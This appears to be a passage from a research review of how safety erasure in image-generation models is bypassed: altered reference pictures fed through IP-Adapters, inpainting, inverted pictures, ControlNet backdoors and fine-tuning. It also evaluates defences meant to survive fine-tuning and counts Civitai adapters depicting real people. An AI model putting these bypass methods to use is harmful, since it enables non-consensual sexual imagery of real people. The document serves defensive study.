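Chen, Dong and Xie (2025), in *Mind the Trojan Horse*, consider an attacker who wants to damage the reputation of an image-generation company. The attacker alters ordinary pictures, such as popular paintings, so slightly that people don't notice, and posts them online. A user downloads one and submits it to the company's service, hoping for a new picture in the same style. The service returns an explicit image, and the user blames the company.

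In this threat model, the attacker never contacts the service and can't access its denoiser. The attacker needs only the image encoder, and IP-Adapters generally use public ones. The company can't distinguish the affected users from anyone else.

Chen and colleagues tested twelve combinations of a base model and an adapter, built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the Chinese model Kolors. Five generated pictures from a prompt and a reference picture, six replaced the face in a portrait, and one, IDM-VTON, showed how clothes would look on a person. The attack also worked on two live services, including IDM-VTON's public demo on Hugging Face.

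The table covers the five prompt-and-picture combinations. It gives the lowest and highest percentages of output that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged, for the more effective of two versions of the attack.

| Weight of the picture ($\lambda$) | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1–0.7 | 1.1–21.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.6–4.5 | 41.8–86.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.7–6.6 | 76.0–94.8 |
| 1.0 | 3.6–7.0 | 77.0–95.8 |

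A user who raises the weight to get a closer match therefore makes the attack more likely to work. With IDM-VTON, the checker flagged 83.3 per cent of the output from altered clothing pictures, compared with 5.4 per cent from unaltered ones. In the portrait task, altered pictures changed whose face appeared, though much less reliably on Kolors than on the other two models.

For comparison, the researchers also used openly explicit reference pictures, and at full weight the checker flagged 96 to 100 per cent of the results, so someone who wants explicit output doesn't need a disguised picture. Nothing had been erased from these base models, so the figures measure how faithfully an adapter passes on a picture's content, not whether it could restore something the model had lost.

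Chen and colleagues tried several defences. An input filter could catch many of the altered pictures, because their CLIP similarity to the word "nudity" is higher than that of ordinary pictures (0.30 on average against 0.17, with one of the adapters). An output filter could block most of the explicit images, though such filters make mistakes. But with either filter, a user with a harmless request gets a refusal, and the company still looks bad.

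They also tested ESD-u, a negative prompt and SLD, which steers the model away from unsafe concepts during generation. All three reduced explicit output on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SLD's stronger settings did this partly by ignoring the reference picture, even when it was harmless. ESD-u and the negative prompt preserved the results for ordinary pictures, but they protected less as $\lambda$ rose. This fits the formula's prediction for ESD-u, which weakened the concept in layers that both terms depend on but did not remove it. None of the three gave users the picture they wanted, because the image encoder had already produced a wrong description of the reference and every later stage worked from it.

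The best remedy tested was a different image encoder, which adversarial training had made less sensitive to small alterations. It reduced explicit output about as much as ESD-u did, and its protection changed little with $\lambda$. The results were also closer to what users had asked for. But the new encoder encodes ordinary pictures a little differently from the one used to train the adapter, which reduces accuracy somewhat, and alterations unlike those used in the adversarial training might still bypass it.

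The technical results are convincing, but nobody knows how often people would come across such pictures. The tests also assumed that a picture reaches the service without loss of quality, while many websites compress uploads. The improved encoder helps only with disguised pictures, and it should still encode an openly explicit one correctly.

### Face-identity adapters

Ye and colleagues admit that their original adapter imitates the content and style of a reference picture but does not reliably reproduce a particular subject. Later adapters specialise in faces. According to Chen and colleagues, these add a face-recognition model, which turns a face into a list of numbers that is similar for different photographs of the same person. That list controls the identity in the new picture, and CLIP's more detailed features control the structure of the face.

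To depict a person the base model doesn't know, users previously had to gather photographs of that person and train a LoRA, a learned word or a DreamBooth model on them. A face-identity adapter is a single file that works for any person.

Supplying a face as a picture makes several safeguards less useful. Erasing a film star's name does little if the user can provide a photograph, and a developer can't erase private individuals whose names the model never learned. A filter that blocks famous names doesn't work when the prompt contains no name. Moderators at hosting sites can look for the name and sample pictures that often come with a LoRA for a real person, but a general face adapter contains nothing about any particular victim. Counts of LoRA files that depict real people will therefore miss the images and videos people make this way.

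A server's operator could still refuse a reference photograph, or ask for evidence that the person agreed.

The specialised face adapters do not always produce better likenesses than the ordinary IP-Adapter. Chen and colleagues compared them with its finer version in the portrait task, using an unaltered reference. The face adapter had the higher face-similarity score with SDXL (0.62 against 0.50), but the ordinary adapter scored higher with Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.58 against 0.47) and Kolors (0.41 against 0.21). The measure has limitations, and these adapters date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

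### Image-to-image and inpainting

An IP-Adapter passes on a summary of a picture. Image-to-image passes on the picture itself, partly covered with noise. The program encodes the source picture as a latent $z_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t\,\epsilon$$

The step $t$ sets the two weights. The denoiser then carries out the remaining steps as if it had produced $z_t$ itself.

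Suppose the source weight $a_t$ is 0.6 and the noise weight $b_t$ is 0.8. If one number in the latent, part of a lighthouse tower, is 1.5 and the noise drawn for it is −0.5, the mixture is $0.6 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times (-0.5) = 0.5$. Nobody could work out the original number from this result alone.

But the tower covers many numbers, each with its own random noise. If 100 of them started at 1.5, their average after mixing will be close to $0.6 \times 1.5 = 0.9$, because the noise mostly cancels out, typically shifting the average by only $0.8 / \sqrt{100} = 0.08$. If the sky beside the tower started at −0.5, its average will be close to −0.3, so the tower is still visible as a bright shape against a darker sky.

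The denoiser can therefore restore a tower by separating broad patterns from random speckle, as it learned to do with every training picture. This doesn't require stored information about how a lighthouse looks, or a link between the shape and the word, so an eraser that broke that link would leave the shape intact. The model must still fill in details that the noise has wiped out, such as the railings and window frames, and erasure may still affect these.

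With more noise, the model has to supply more of the picture. At a source weight of 0.1 and a noise weight of about 0.995, the tower's average falls to 0.15, hardly more than the noise's typical effect of 0.1, so the result depends mostly on the prompt and the model's training.

In inpainting, the user marks an area of a picture and the model fills it in to match the surroundings. The rest of the picture stays unchanged, so the model doesn't need to have learned what it shows. For NCII, this means that a photograph can supply a person's likeness even if the developer has erased that person from the model. The model must still generate any nudity that isn't in the photograph, so durably erasing nudity from the model would still help.

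Lu and colleagues took models from which a concept had been erased and used them to fill gaps in pictures of that concept. A classifier found the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, compared with 78 per cent for the unedited model. But the classifier was applied to the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied, which can make the erasures look less effective than they were. The researchers also used a fairer measure, how closely the filled area alone matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7, so the erasures had some effect, though it varied considerably by method.

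In the picture-finishing test, the concept appeared less often when the unedited model supplied less of the picture. When that model did only the first five steps instead of ten, the share of pictures showing the concept fell from 62 to 43 per cent with UCE and from 21 to 3 per cent with STEREO.

### Erased models that receive a picture

Two studies from 2025 tested picture inputs on a larger scale, both with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten editing methods by giving the edited models a single reference picture per concept. The table gives the percentage of results in which a classifier found the concept, averaged over the ten methods.

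| Erased concept | Prompt alone | Prompt and a noisy image | Prompt and the reference picture | Reference picture alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 19.0 | 15.4 | 69.2 | 83.2 |
| Church | 26.4 | 13.6 | 34.6 | 15.2 |
| Van Gogh's style | 59.6 | 26.2 | 37.2 | 0.0 |

The parachute came back easily, and more often when the reference picture was used without a prompt. The church came back slightly more often than with the prompt alone, and Van Gogh's style less often. But the noisy image made all three appear less often, so supplying any picture seems to reduce how often they return. Compared with the noisy image, the reference picture made all three appear more often, especially the parachute.

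Styles may be harder to carry over than a large, simple shape like a parachute because they depend on brushwork and other fine detail, which noise destroys first. But Liu and colleagues used only one reference picture for each concept, so the differences could also come from their choice of pictures. They also built pictures specifically to defeat the erasures, which succeeded in 73 to 97 per cent of cases across the three concepts.

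In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared words, learned words and pictures as inputs. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday categories such as airplanes, cats and ships. For the picture test they used inversion, which runs the denoising steps backwards to find a grid of noise from which the model would rebuild a given picture. Editing programs use inversion because ordinary image-to-image often damages details of the source picture.

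A learned word or a noise grid can come from the erased model itself or from the original, so they tried both. A detector looked for the erased object in the results. These are its percentages, with an empty prompt in the last two columns:

| Eraser | Plain prompt | Learned word from the erased model | Learned word from the original | Noise grid from the erased model | Noise grid from the original |
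|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 91.1 | 41.2 | 92.9 | 57.3 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 90.4 | 35.7 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 56.0 | 12.4 | 94.4 | 79.0 |

The fourth column shows how well learned words made for the original model work on an erased copy. With ESD and UCE, they brought objects back more often than plain prompts did, but far less often than words made for the erased model. With Receler, they didn't help at all. LoRA files, which change the weights, could behave differently.

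Inverted pictures defeated all three erasers, including Receler, whose training against hostile prompts had protected it from the benchmark's text attack. UCE's figure was 95.2 per cent because its edit takes effect only when particular words appear. With an empty prompt, the erased model follows almost exactly the same steps as the original.

Typing the name of the erased object made it less likely to return. When the prompt named the object and the noise grid came from the erased model, the detector still found the object in more than half of the pictures, but in fewer than with an empty prompt. Liu and colleagues' results for the parachute showed the same pattern. The eraser responds to the word, so a user may avoid triggering it by leaving the word out.

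Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods disrupt the link between text and image instead of fully erasing the concept. The learned words support this, but the inverted pictures are weaker evidence. An inverted grid already encodes the airplane, and an empty prompt gives the model no instruction to change it, so the model may simply be copying the picture.

If so, better erasure can't solve the whole problem, since even a model with no trace of a concept might preserve it when it appears in an input picture.

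Weng and colleagues also propose a partial repair, IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses cross-attention to find the areas of the latent most closely tied to the erased concept and replaces them with fresh noise. The model then has to fill these areas itself, and the eraser has weakened its ability to draw the concept. In the hardest case, the share of pictures with the erased object fell from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD, from 94.4 to 42.2 per cent for Receler and from 94.9 to 54.4 per cent for UCE. IRECE needs no retraining, but it is part of the program that runs the model, so a home user can leave it out.

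### ControlNet

A ControlNet supplies only a layout, such as an outline or a stick figure in a certain pose. Zhang and colleagues copy 13 of the denoiser's 25 blocks, namely its encoder (the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid) and the middle block, and train the copy while the original stays locked. For one block, the calculation is

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + \mathcal{Z}_2\big(F(x + \mathcal{Z}_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

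Here $x$ is the block's normal input, $c$ now stands for the layout's features, $\Theta$ are the locked weights and $\Theta_c$ are the copy's weights. $\mathcal{Z}_1$ and $\mathcal{Z}_2$ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero.

Because of these zeros, the copy contributes nothing when training begins. Without them, the untrained copy would feed random disturbance into a model that already works well. If the locked block produces 3 and the copy produces 2, the output is $3 + 0 \times 2 = 3$, the same as without the ControlNet. If training later raises the connecting weight to 0.5, the output becomes 4. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the copy starts following layouts suddenly at some point in training, rather than gradually.

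ControlNet's developers also left out half of the prompts during training so the copy would learn to recognise objects from their layout. A trained ControlNet can often identify what an outline shows and draw it without a prompt.

A layout still leaves a lot to the model. The outline of a church fixes the position of the tower, windows and cross, but the model has to supply the stone, glass and light. A stick figure provides even less, fixing the position of the limbs but not the person's identity or clothes. Supplying a layout therefore differs from giving image-to-image a source picture that already contains forbidden content.

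The difference is smaller for concepts that consist mainly of a shape. For example, ESD's erasure of churches mostly removed their crosses, and an outline containing a cross might restore them. But an outline of a Van Gogh painting would carry little of his colour or brushwork.

A ControlNet might also help restore an erased concept through its own weights, regardless of the layout it is given. A ControlNet made for an ordinary Stable Diffusion model contains a retrained copy of about half of that model's denoiser, including cross-attention layers that process the prompt. If a user attaches it to an erased version of the model, the prompt would pass through both the model's edited layers and the ControlNet's copy, which never went through the erasure. It is unknown whether enough of the concept would get through, since the copy was trained to convey layout.

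No one seems to have published a test of an erased model with a ControlNet attached. *M-ErasureBench* covers neither ControlNet nor IP-Adapter. Results from inverted pictures are a poor guide to ControlNet's effect, because an outline holds only a fraction of what is in the source picture, while an inverted grid holds nearly all of it.

*Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) also shows that someone can train a ControlNet to produce explicit images in response to certain inputs and behave normally otherwise.

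### Models with editing built in

Newer models often accept a picture without an add-on. An instruction-based editor takes a picture and a sentence such as "make the boat red", and returns the edited picture. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) ranks the recent models FLUX Kontext and Qwen-Image highest on most of the harder edits, including changes to particular objects. Performance still drops when users make several edits in a row.

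Many of these editors are multimodal diffusion transformers, whose shared attention layers blur the distinction between a protected text path and an open picture path. A built-in picture input could help a developer prevent misuse, because the developer can train and test the model with pictures as well as words before release. Some of the attacks that Black Forest Labs commissioned on FLUX.2 included pictures. But everyone who downloads an editor can also edit photographs without finding or installing anything else.

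Research on safeguards lags behind. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) states that no effective safety methods exist for editing in this type of model, and proposes one that limits how unsafe information flows through the attention layers. An earlier method, *ACE* (2025), changes the model's predictions both with and without a prompt. The model should then avoid a concept even if the user never mentions it, which makes this a sensible response to the weakness of word-based erasure. The change could also affect pictures unrelated to the concept, because classifier-free guidance uses the prediction without a prompt at every step.

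A safeguard for an editor must also consider the picture the user supplies. "Make this brighter" is a harmless instruction, but some pictures should not be edited at all. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) pairs 660 safe and unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions, none of which refers to anything in a particular picture, for a total of 5,940 requests. If a system refuses an instruction for the unsafe pictures and accepts it for the safe ones, it must be reacting to the pictures. The paper's title suggests that current systems respond to the text but overlook what the picture shows.

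## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Most erasure methods make a model safer at release but don't account for the training that users do afterwards. Some researchers have set a more demanding goal. They want relearning an erased concept to be slow or expensive, and training on anything else to work as usual without bringing the concept back.

These requirements conflict, because the easiest way to stop a model from relearning something is to stop it from learning at all. They also cover both attackers who deliberately fine-tune a model on explicit pictures and hobbyists or companies that revive a concept by accident. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that such accidents also affect companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because a customer's harmless training can weaken the safeguards even if the weights never leave the company's servers.

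Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, called this kind of protection "immunizing" a model. The developer has to do it before releasing the weights. Earlier tools such as Glaze and Mist relied on artists to protect their own pictures by altering them almost invisibly, so that a model trained on them failed to pick up the style. Zheng and Yeh found that ordinary JPEG compression defeated Mist.

### Training against a simulated user

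With ordinary erasure, a developer measures how badly the model draws Van Gogh's style now. With IMMA, the developer measures how badly it draws the style after somebody has tried to teach it. Lightly simplified, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(D_1;\theta,\phi^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\; L(D_2;\theta,\phi)$$

$L$ is the usual noise-prediction error, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are separate samples of pictures of the forbidden concept. The developer controls $\theta$, the weights to be published. The user controls $\phi$, which might be a LoRA file's matrices, a learned word or the model's own weights. In the right-hand formula, or lower level, the user trains $\phi$ to make the error small. In the left-hand formula, or upper level, the developer picks $\theta$ so that the error is still large after this training.

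Suppose one version of a model has an error of 1.0 on Van Gogh's paintings, which falls to 0.2 after the simulated training. Another version starts at 0.9 and falls only to 0.8. A developer who compared only the errors before this training would choose the first version, but the two-level objective favours the second because its error stays high afterwards.

Solving this exactly would take a complete fine-tuning run for every small change to $\theta$. Zheng and Yeh instead simulate one training step in each round, continuing from where the previous round's simulated user stopped. The lower level is necessary, because when they dropped it and only maximised the error, the model produced poor pictures even after being trained on an unrelated object.

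Researchers tested IMMA on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with one of ten objects erased by ESD. After LoRA training on the erased object, a classifier recognised that object in 45.5 per cent of pictures without IMMA and 2.2 per cent with IMMA. But IMMA also cut recognition of the other nine objects from 70.6 to 49.3 per cent. This is unsurprising because nothing in its objective rewards preserving the model's other abilities.

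The nudity results were weaker. After LoRA training, the ESD model produced about 60 per cent fewer detections of nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, and the version with IMMA produced about 80 per cent fewer. IMMA therefore halved the number of detections, but many remained.

Zheng and Yeh also conclude that IMMA doesn't hurt people who want to teach the model something else, but their measure shows only that IMMA disrupts the learning of other concepts less than that of the forbidden one.

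### Protecting the model's other abilities

Four later defences try to limit this damage:

- Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, add a simulated attack to existing erasure methods.
- Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between damaging the forbidden concept and training on safe pictures.
- Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, present ResAlign, which simulates many kinds of user.
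- Aladawi and colleagues adapt projected gradient unlearning (PGU), a method from image classification, to harden a model after erasure.

| Defence | What the developer simulates | What the developer protects | How long it held | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | One step at a time on the forbidden concept | Nothing explicitly | Through a short LoRA run, for objects | Large loss of other abilities |
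| Meta-unlearning | Training on the forbidden concept | Ordinary pictures, unless someone attacks | Nudity began returning within 50 steps, but more slowly | 2 or 12 hours, depending on the source |
| GIFT | No attack | Pictures of safe concepts | About 600 steps for Van Gogh, 2,500 for explicit content | Some loss of quality |
| ResAlign | 5 to 30 steps of varied training | Predictions for harmless prompts | 500 steps on harmless pictures | About 1 hour |
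| PGU | No attack | Concepts that look like the erased one | Ten stages for Van Gogh, fewer than four for golf balls | About 6 minutes |

The unusual feature of meta-unlearning is that Gao and colleagues want the model to break if someone attacks it. To the usual erasure objective they add

$$\min_{\theta}\; -L(\theta';D_{\text{bad}})-\zeta\left[L(\theta';D_{\text{good}})-L(\theta;D_{\text{good}})\right]$$

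where $\theta'$ is what the weights become after simulated training on forbidden pictures. The first term rewards the developer if the model still draws those pictures badly. The bracket measures how much worse the model has become at ordinary pictures, and $\zeta$ sets how much this counts. Somebody who trains nudity back into the model should therefore lose the ability to draw skin and bodies properly, while a user who trains on harmless pictures should notice nothing.

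The self-destruction only partly worked. After one step of training on explicit pictures, the model could no longer draw a recognisable woman. Over the next 11 steps it started to regain the ability, although the pictures remained poor.

Meta-unlearning also failed to stop nudity from returning. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on a varied set of explicit pictures, 34.5 per cent of the output from an ESD-u model contained nudity, compared with 26.1 per cent for the meta-unlearned version. Much of this gap existed before the attack, when the figures were 6.3 and 0 per cent, so the increases were almost the same. With UCE, the meta-unlearned model's figure rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 20 for the ordinary UCE model, though it ended lower.

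Meta-unlearning did much better at preventing fine-tuning from accidentally restoring nudity. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on harmless pictures, nudity appeared in 26.8 per cent of the UCE model's output and 4.2 per cent of the meta-unlearned version's.

GIFT also has two levels, but the lower level trains the model on safe pictures instead of simulating an attack. The upper level raises the error on the forbidden concept and pushes the model's internal signals for that concept towards random noise. Abdalla and colleagues borrowed the use of noise from work on language models. A model can draw a concept badly while its inner layers still hold most of the information about it, which leaves later training little to rebuild.

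In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an ESD model relearned Van Gogh's style within 100 steps. GIFT blocked the style until about step 600, when the model began copying its training pictures but still could not paint a cat in the style. IMMA resisted longer, with the model producing noise throughout, but it also made it harder for the model to learn safe concepts.

GIFT's longest result, 2,500 steps for explicit content, is supported mainly by sample pictures rather than a rate over many outputs. The method also protects against only one concept at a time. When Abdalla and colleagues gave the protected model extra training on a harmless landscape prompt, it became more resistant to relearning explicit content, whereas erased models usually become less resistant. They don't explain this result, which deserves a follow-up.

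### Blocking directions instead of simulating attacks

PGU relies on geometry. For a golf ball, the developer picks things that look similar, such as pearls, eggs and ping-pong balls, and records which directions in each layer's input they use most. The developer then trains the erased model a little further but removes the part of every update that lies along those directions:

$$g_{\perp}=g-gP$$

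Here $g$ is a proposed update to a layer's weights, and $P$ is a matrix that picks out the part of $g$ along the recorded directions. If the only recorded direction is (1, 0) and the proposed update is (3, 2), the developer applies (0, 2).

PGU worked better with objects that looked like the erased one than with objects of the same type. With pearls and eggs, a model that had golf balls erased by ESD-u started generating golf balls again at the fourth stage of training on other concepts instead of the first. With tennis balls and footballs, it did so at the second stage. PGU made no difference for ESD-x, which had edited only cross-attention.

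The projection guarantees that the developer's extra updates leave the layer's response to the recorded directions unchanged, but it doesn't restrict a later user, who trains without it. The mathematics therefore doesn't support Aladawi and colleagues' claim that the projection guarantees later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, and their own golf ball results contradict it.

Their success with Van Gogh is also narrow. They count a style as revived only if a classifier recognises it in at least 30 per cent of pictures and the pictures also match the prompt well enough. PGU lowered the peak recognition rate from 71.4 to 28.6 per cent, which is a large improvement but only just below the threshold.

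### Simulating many kinds of user

ResAlign returns to simulation, and its main target is the user who means no harm. The developer minimises

$$h(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)+\beta\left[h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-h(\theta)\right]$$

The harmfulness $h$ is the negative of the noise-prediction error on explicit pictures, so a model that draws them well scores high. $R$ measures how far the model's predictions for harmless prompts differ from the original model's, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after simulated fine-tuning. The bracket is therefore the harmfulness that returns during fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms.

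To reduce that bracket, the developer has to know how a change to the published weights would affect the fine-tuned ones. Tracing this back through every training step takes so much memory that Li, Gu and colleagues could manage only three steps on an A100 graphics processor. They assume instead that fine-tuning ends close to where it began:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\; L(\theta';D)+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

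The second term penalises distance from the starting weights, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes the penalty stronger. For example, suppose a model has one weight, the user's error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta'-4)^2$, and $\gamma=1$. Fine-tuning then moves a published weight of 2 to 3, and a published weight of 3 to 3.5. Raising the published weight by 1 therefore raises the final weight by 0.5, so half of the developer's change survives. A cruder shortcut, which assumes that all of the change survives, left 16 per cent of the output explicit in one test, compared with 7 per cent for ResAlign.

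The variety of the simulations mattered even more. With one fixed simulation, 18.3 per cent of the output was explicit after fine-tuning. Varying the pictures reduced this to 3.2 per cent, and varying the training method and settings as well reduced it to 1.9 per cent.

The next table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found sexual content after 200 steps of full fine-tuning on harmless pictures. DreamBench++ is a set of pictures for testing personalisation, and DiffusionDB is a collection of pictures people made with Stable Diffusion. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 36.0%.

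| Safeguard | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| IMMA | not reported | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Meta-unlearning | not reported | 11.3 | 15.2 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

AdvUnlearn did much worse here than against LoRA files, probably because Li, Gu and colleagues also trained the text encoder, which is the part AdvUnlearn edits.

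The DiffusionDB column may slightly overstate ResAlign's lead, because the simulated users had trained on other material from the same collection. But ResAlign also had a large lead on DreamBench++, which was not part of the simulation.

ResAlign also interferes least with ordinary fine-tuning. Li, Gu and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach a protected model a particular dog, LoRA to teach it the Pokémon style, and two further methods to teach it other subjects. The results resembled the reference pictures nearly as closely as an unprotected model's did (0.86 against 0.88 for the dog, on a scale where 1 is identical). Given explicit prompts, the protected model produced sexual images at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

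As a side effect, the protection makes the model draw distorted bodies or mosaic patterns for explicit prompts and for some innocent ones that resemble them. Combining ResAlign with ESD's gentler training target should give more coherent pictures, but 8 to 12 per cent of the combined method's output was explicit after LoRA training.

To explain why ResAlign works, its developers treat fine-tuning as a small random shift in the weights, $\sigma z$. If the components of $z$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected rise in harmfulness is approximately

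$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(\theta+\sigma z)-h(\theta)\right]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2 h(\theta)$$

The trace on the right adds up the curvature of $h$ in every direction. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a total curvature of 8 gives a rise of 1, while a total curvature of 2 gives a rise of 0.25. ResAlign therefore favours weights in regions where harmfulness is fairly flat.

Treating weight changes as random is reasonable for training on unrelated material, but an attacker who trains on explicit pictures pushes the weights in whichever direction restores explicit output fastest. The theory therefore offers less reason to expect protection in that case.

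The tests show the same weakness. In one, Li, Gu and colleagues imitated an attacker who knew about ResAlign and pushed the weights away from the protected region. After the model was trained only on explicit pictures, about 24 per cent of its output was sexual, two-thirds of the unedited model's rate. The researchers count this as a failed attack because it did no better than standard fine-tuning on the same pictures. But that means standard fine-tuning also restored most of what ResAlign had suppressed.

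### What a fair test would include

No independent group has run the same test on all five defences. Each team ran its own comparisons, and even the time meta-unlearning takes is uncertain. Aladawi and colleagues put it at about two hours, while Li, Gu and colleagues measured 12 hours. Step counts are not directly comparable either, because how much one step changes a model depends on the training settings.

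The AdvUnlearn result shows that a fair test would begin by fine-tuning every part of the model that the safeguard altered. Safety before fine-tuning is a poor guide to safety afterwards. RACE, an eraser trained to resist hostile prompts, let through less explicit material than RECE at first (3.1 against 4.3 per cent), but more after training on DiffusionDB (21.7 against 11.6 per cent).

The test should also use harmless, mixed and entirely forbidden training pictures, and report the results at many points during training. A useful summary would be the slowdown

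$$S=\frac{k_{\text{protected}}}{k_{\text{erased}}}$$

where each $k$ is the number of steps before a concept returns to some fixed level, under identical training. In GIFT's test on Van Gogh's style, for example, $S$ was at least about 6. The same test should measure how quickly both models learn something harmless, since a defence that slows all learning sixfold has not singled out the forbidden concept.

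IMMA, GIFT and ResAlign were all tested against LoRA and DreamBooth, while the main tests of meta-unlearning and PGU fine-tuned the model itself. Only the ResAlign paper appears to test attackers who adapt their training to the defence. It also tests models based on SDXL, but most of the evidence across the five papers comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and none of them covers video generators.

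None of the five defences seems to have been tested against an IP-Adapter or a LoRA made for the original, unprotected model, and these could be serious gaps. Immunisation works by making training less effective, but a finished LoRA contains changes already learned on another model, so loading it involves no training. An IP-Adapter likewise comes with its own trained matrices and gets the forbidden content from a picture. Either might still work badly on a protected model because that model's weights differ from the original's, but these defences were not designed to control compatibility.

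Recent work on robust erasure often sets a lower standard than surviving fine-tuning. Li and colleagues define an attack as a search for inputs that bring back an erased concept while the weights stay fixed, so their eraser, CeFlune, could resist such attacks and still fail under LoRA training.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

Critics can fairly say that these defences only delay a determined attacker, and Li, Gu and colleagues largely agree. They consider perfect resistance to harmful data very difficult and perhaps impossible, because an attacker can teach the model the forbidden concept as if it were new, and diffusion models learn well from a few examples.

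The delay may also be short. Liu and Zhang needed less than seven minutes to restore an object to an ordinary erased model. If a defence made that take six times as long, it would still take less than 42 minutes.

The reply is that many offenders would never get that far. Kamachee and colleagues argue that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it doesn't prevent all of it. They point out that people could already fake sexual pictures before 2022, but needed time and skill to make convincing ones. Someone who can follow a simple app may not know how to collect training pictures, recognize a failed training run, or try again with different settings.

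This is a good argument for defences that make relearning unreliable. It is weaker for defences that only slow relearning down, because someone who can start a training run can usually leave it running overnight. Even unreliable relearning needs to succeed only once if the successful attacker shares the result.

The case for these safeguards is stronger where the risk is that fine-tuning will undo them by accident. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could benefit most, because it chooses the training method and can screen customers' pictures for explicit material. ResAlign's best results come from similar conditions, and an hour of computing would cost such a company very little.

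None of the major developers discussed so far has said publicly that it uses such a defence. The developers of the ten video-model families that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported no suppression training after the main training run. Black Forest Labs reported such training for its image models, but its FLUX.2 evaluation did not establish whether the effect survives fine-tuning.

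## How many adapters target real people, and who uses them

Safeguards that make a concept slow to relearn are less useful because people often don't have to train their own add-ons. By the end of 2024, Civitai offered more than 30,000 finished adapters for depicting specific real people, mostly women. Researchers have counted these files in several ways, but none of the counts measure what people did with the files after downloading them.

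### Adapters for named people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, listed every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. About 80 per cent were LoRA files, which take only a few photographs and a good home computer to make. A separate search found about 200 more models of real people on Hugging Face.

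The paper uses "deepfake" for any model meant to depict an identifiable person, whether sexually or not. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the Civitai files "sexy", but only 77 files "nude" and 46 "nsfw". The low counts are weak evidence, because Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people and uploaders had good reason to avoid those words. Some of the files may be harmless fan projects, but a user can load a portrait adapter into a model that draws nudity, whatever the adapter's maker intended. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many of the files work for making nude pictures.

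Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because someone may download a file and never open it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. The average file had about 430 downloads, but the 100 most popular accounted for nearly a tenth of the total. Of those 100, 97 depicted women, mainly actors and musicians, and 14 depicted adult performers. One account had uploaded 975 of the files, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one.

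Not everyone depicted by a "Celebrity" adapter was famous. More than 1,000 of the files had tags referring to Instagram, and at least one was of someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

To find out which base models people used, Hawkins and colleagues searched both sites for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They dropped rarely downloaded ones and classified the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. An adapter named after a television character counted as depicting a real person if it reproduced the actor. Seven per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29 per cent of the Flux variants depicted real people, and 96 per cent of those depicted women. By December 2024, four months after Flux came out, 44 per cent of that month's Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. These shares apply only to files that named their base model in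 the title, which most of the "Celebrity" files evidently did not.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found a similar total using a different label. They collected Civitai's records for 231,252 models, including 221,304 adapters, of which 33,804, or 15 per cent, had a "person of interest" flag for real people. The agreement is encouraging, but both counts rely on labels on the same site over nearly the same period. Both would miss a file with neither the tag nor the flag.

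Some uploaders disguised names by replacing letters with digits or symbols. After decoding these and removing fictional characters, group models and uncertain cases, Wagner and Cetinic were left with 16,078 names. They then used a language model to guess each person's profession and country, so those details are less reliable than the number of names.

Both studies describe Civitai before May 2025, when it banned adapters of real people. Users then re-uploaded thousands of them elsewhere, so neither study can show how many are available now.

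### What people post and pay for

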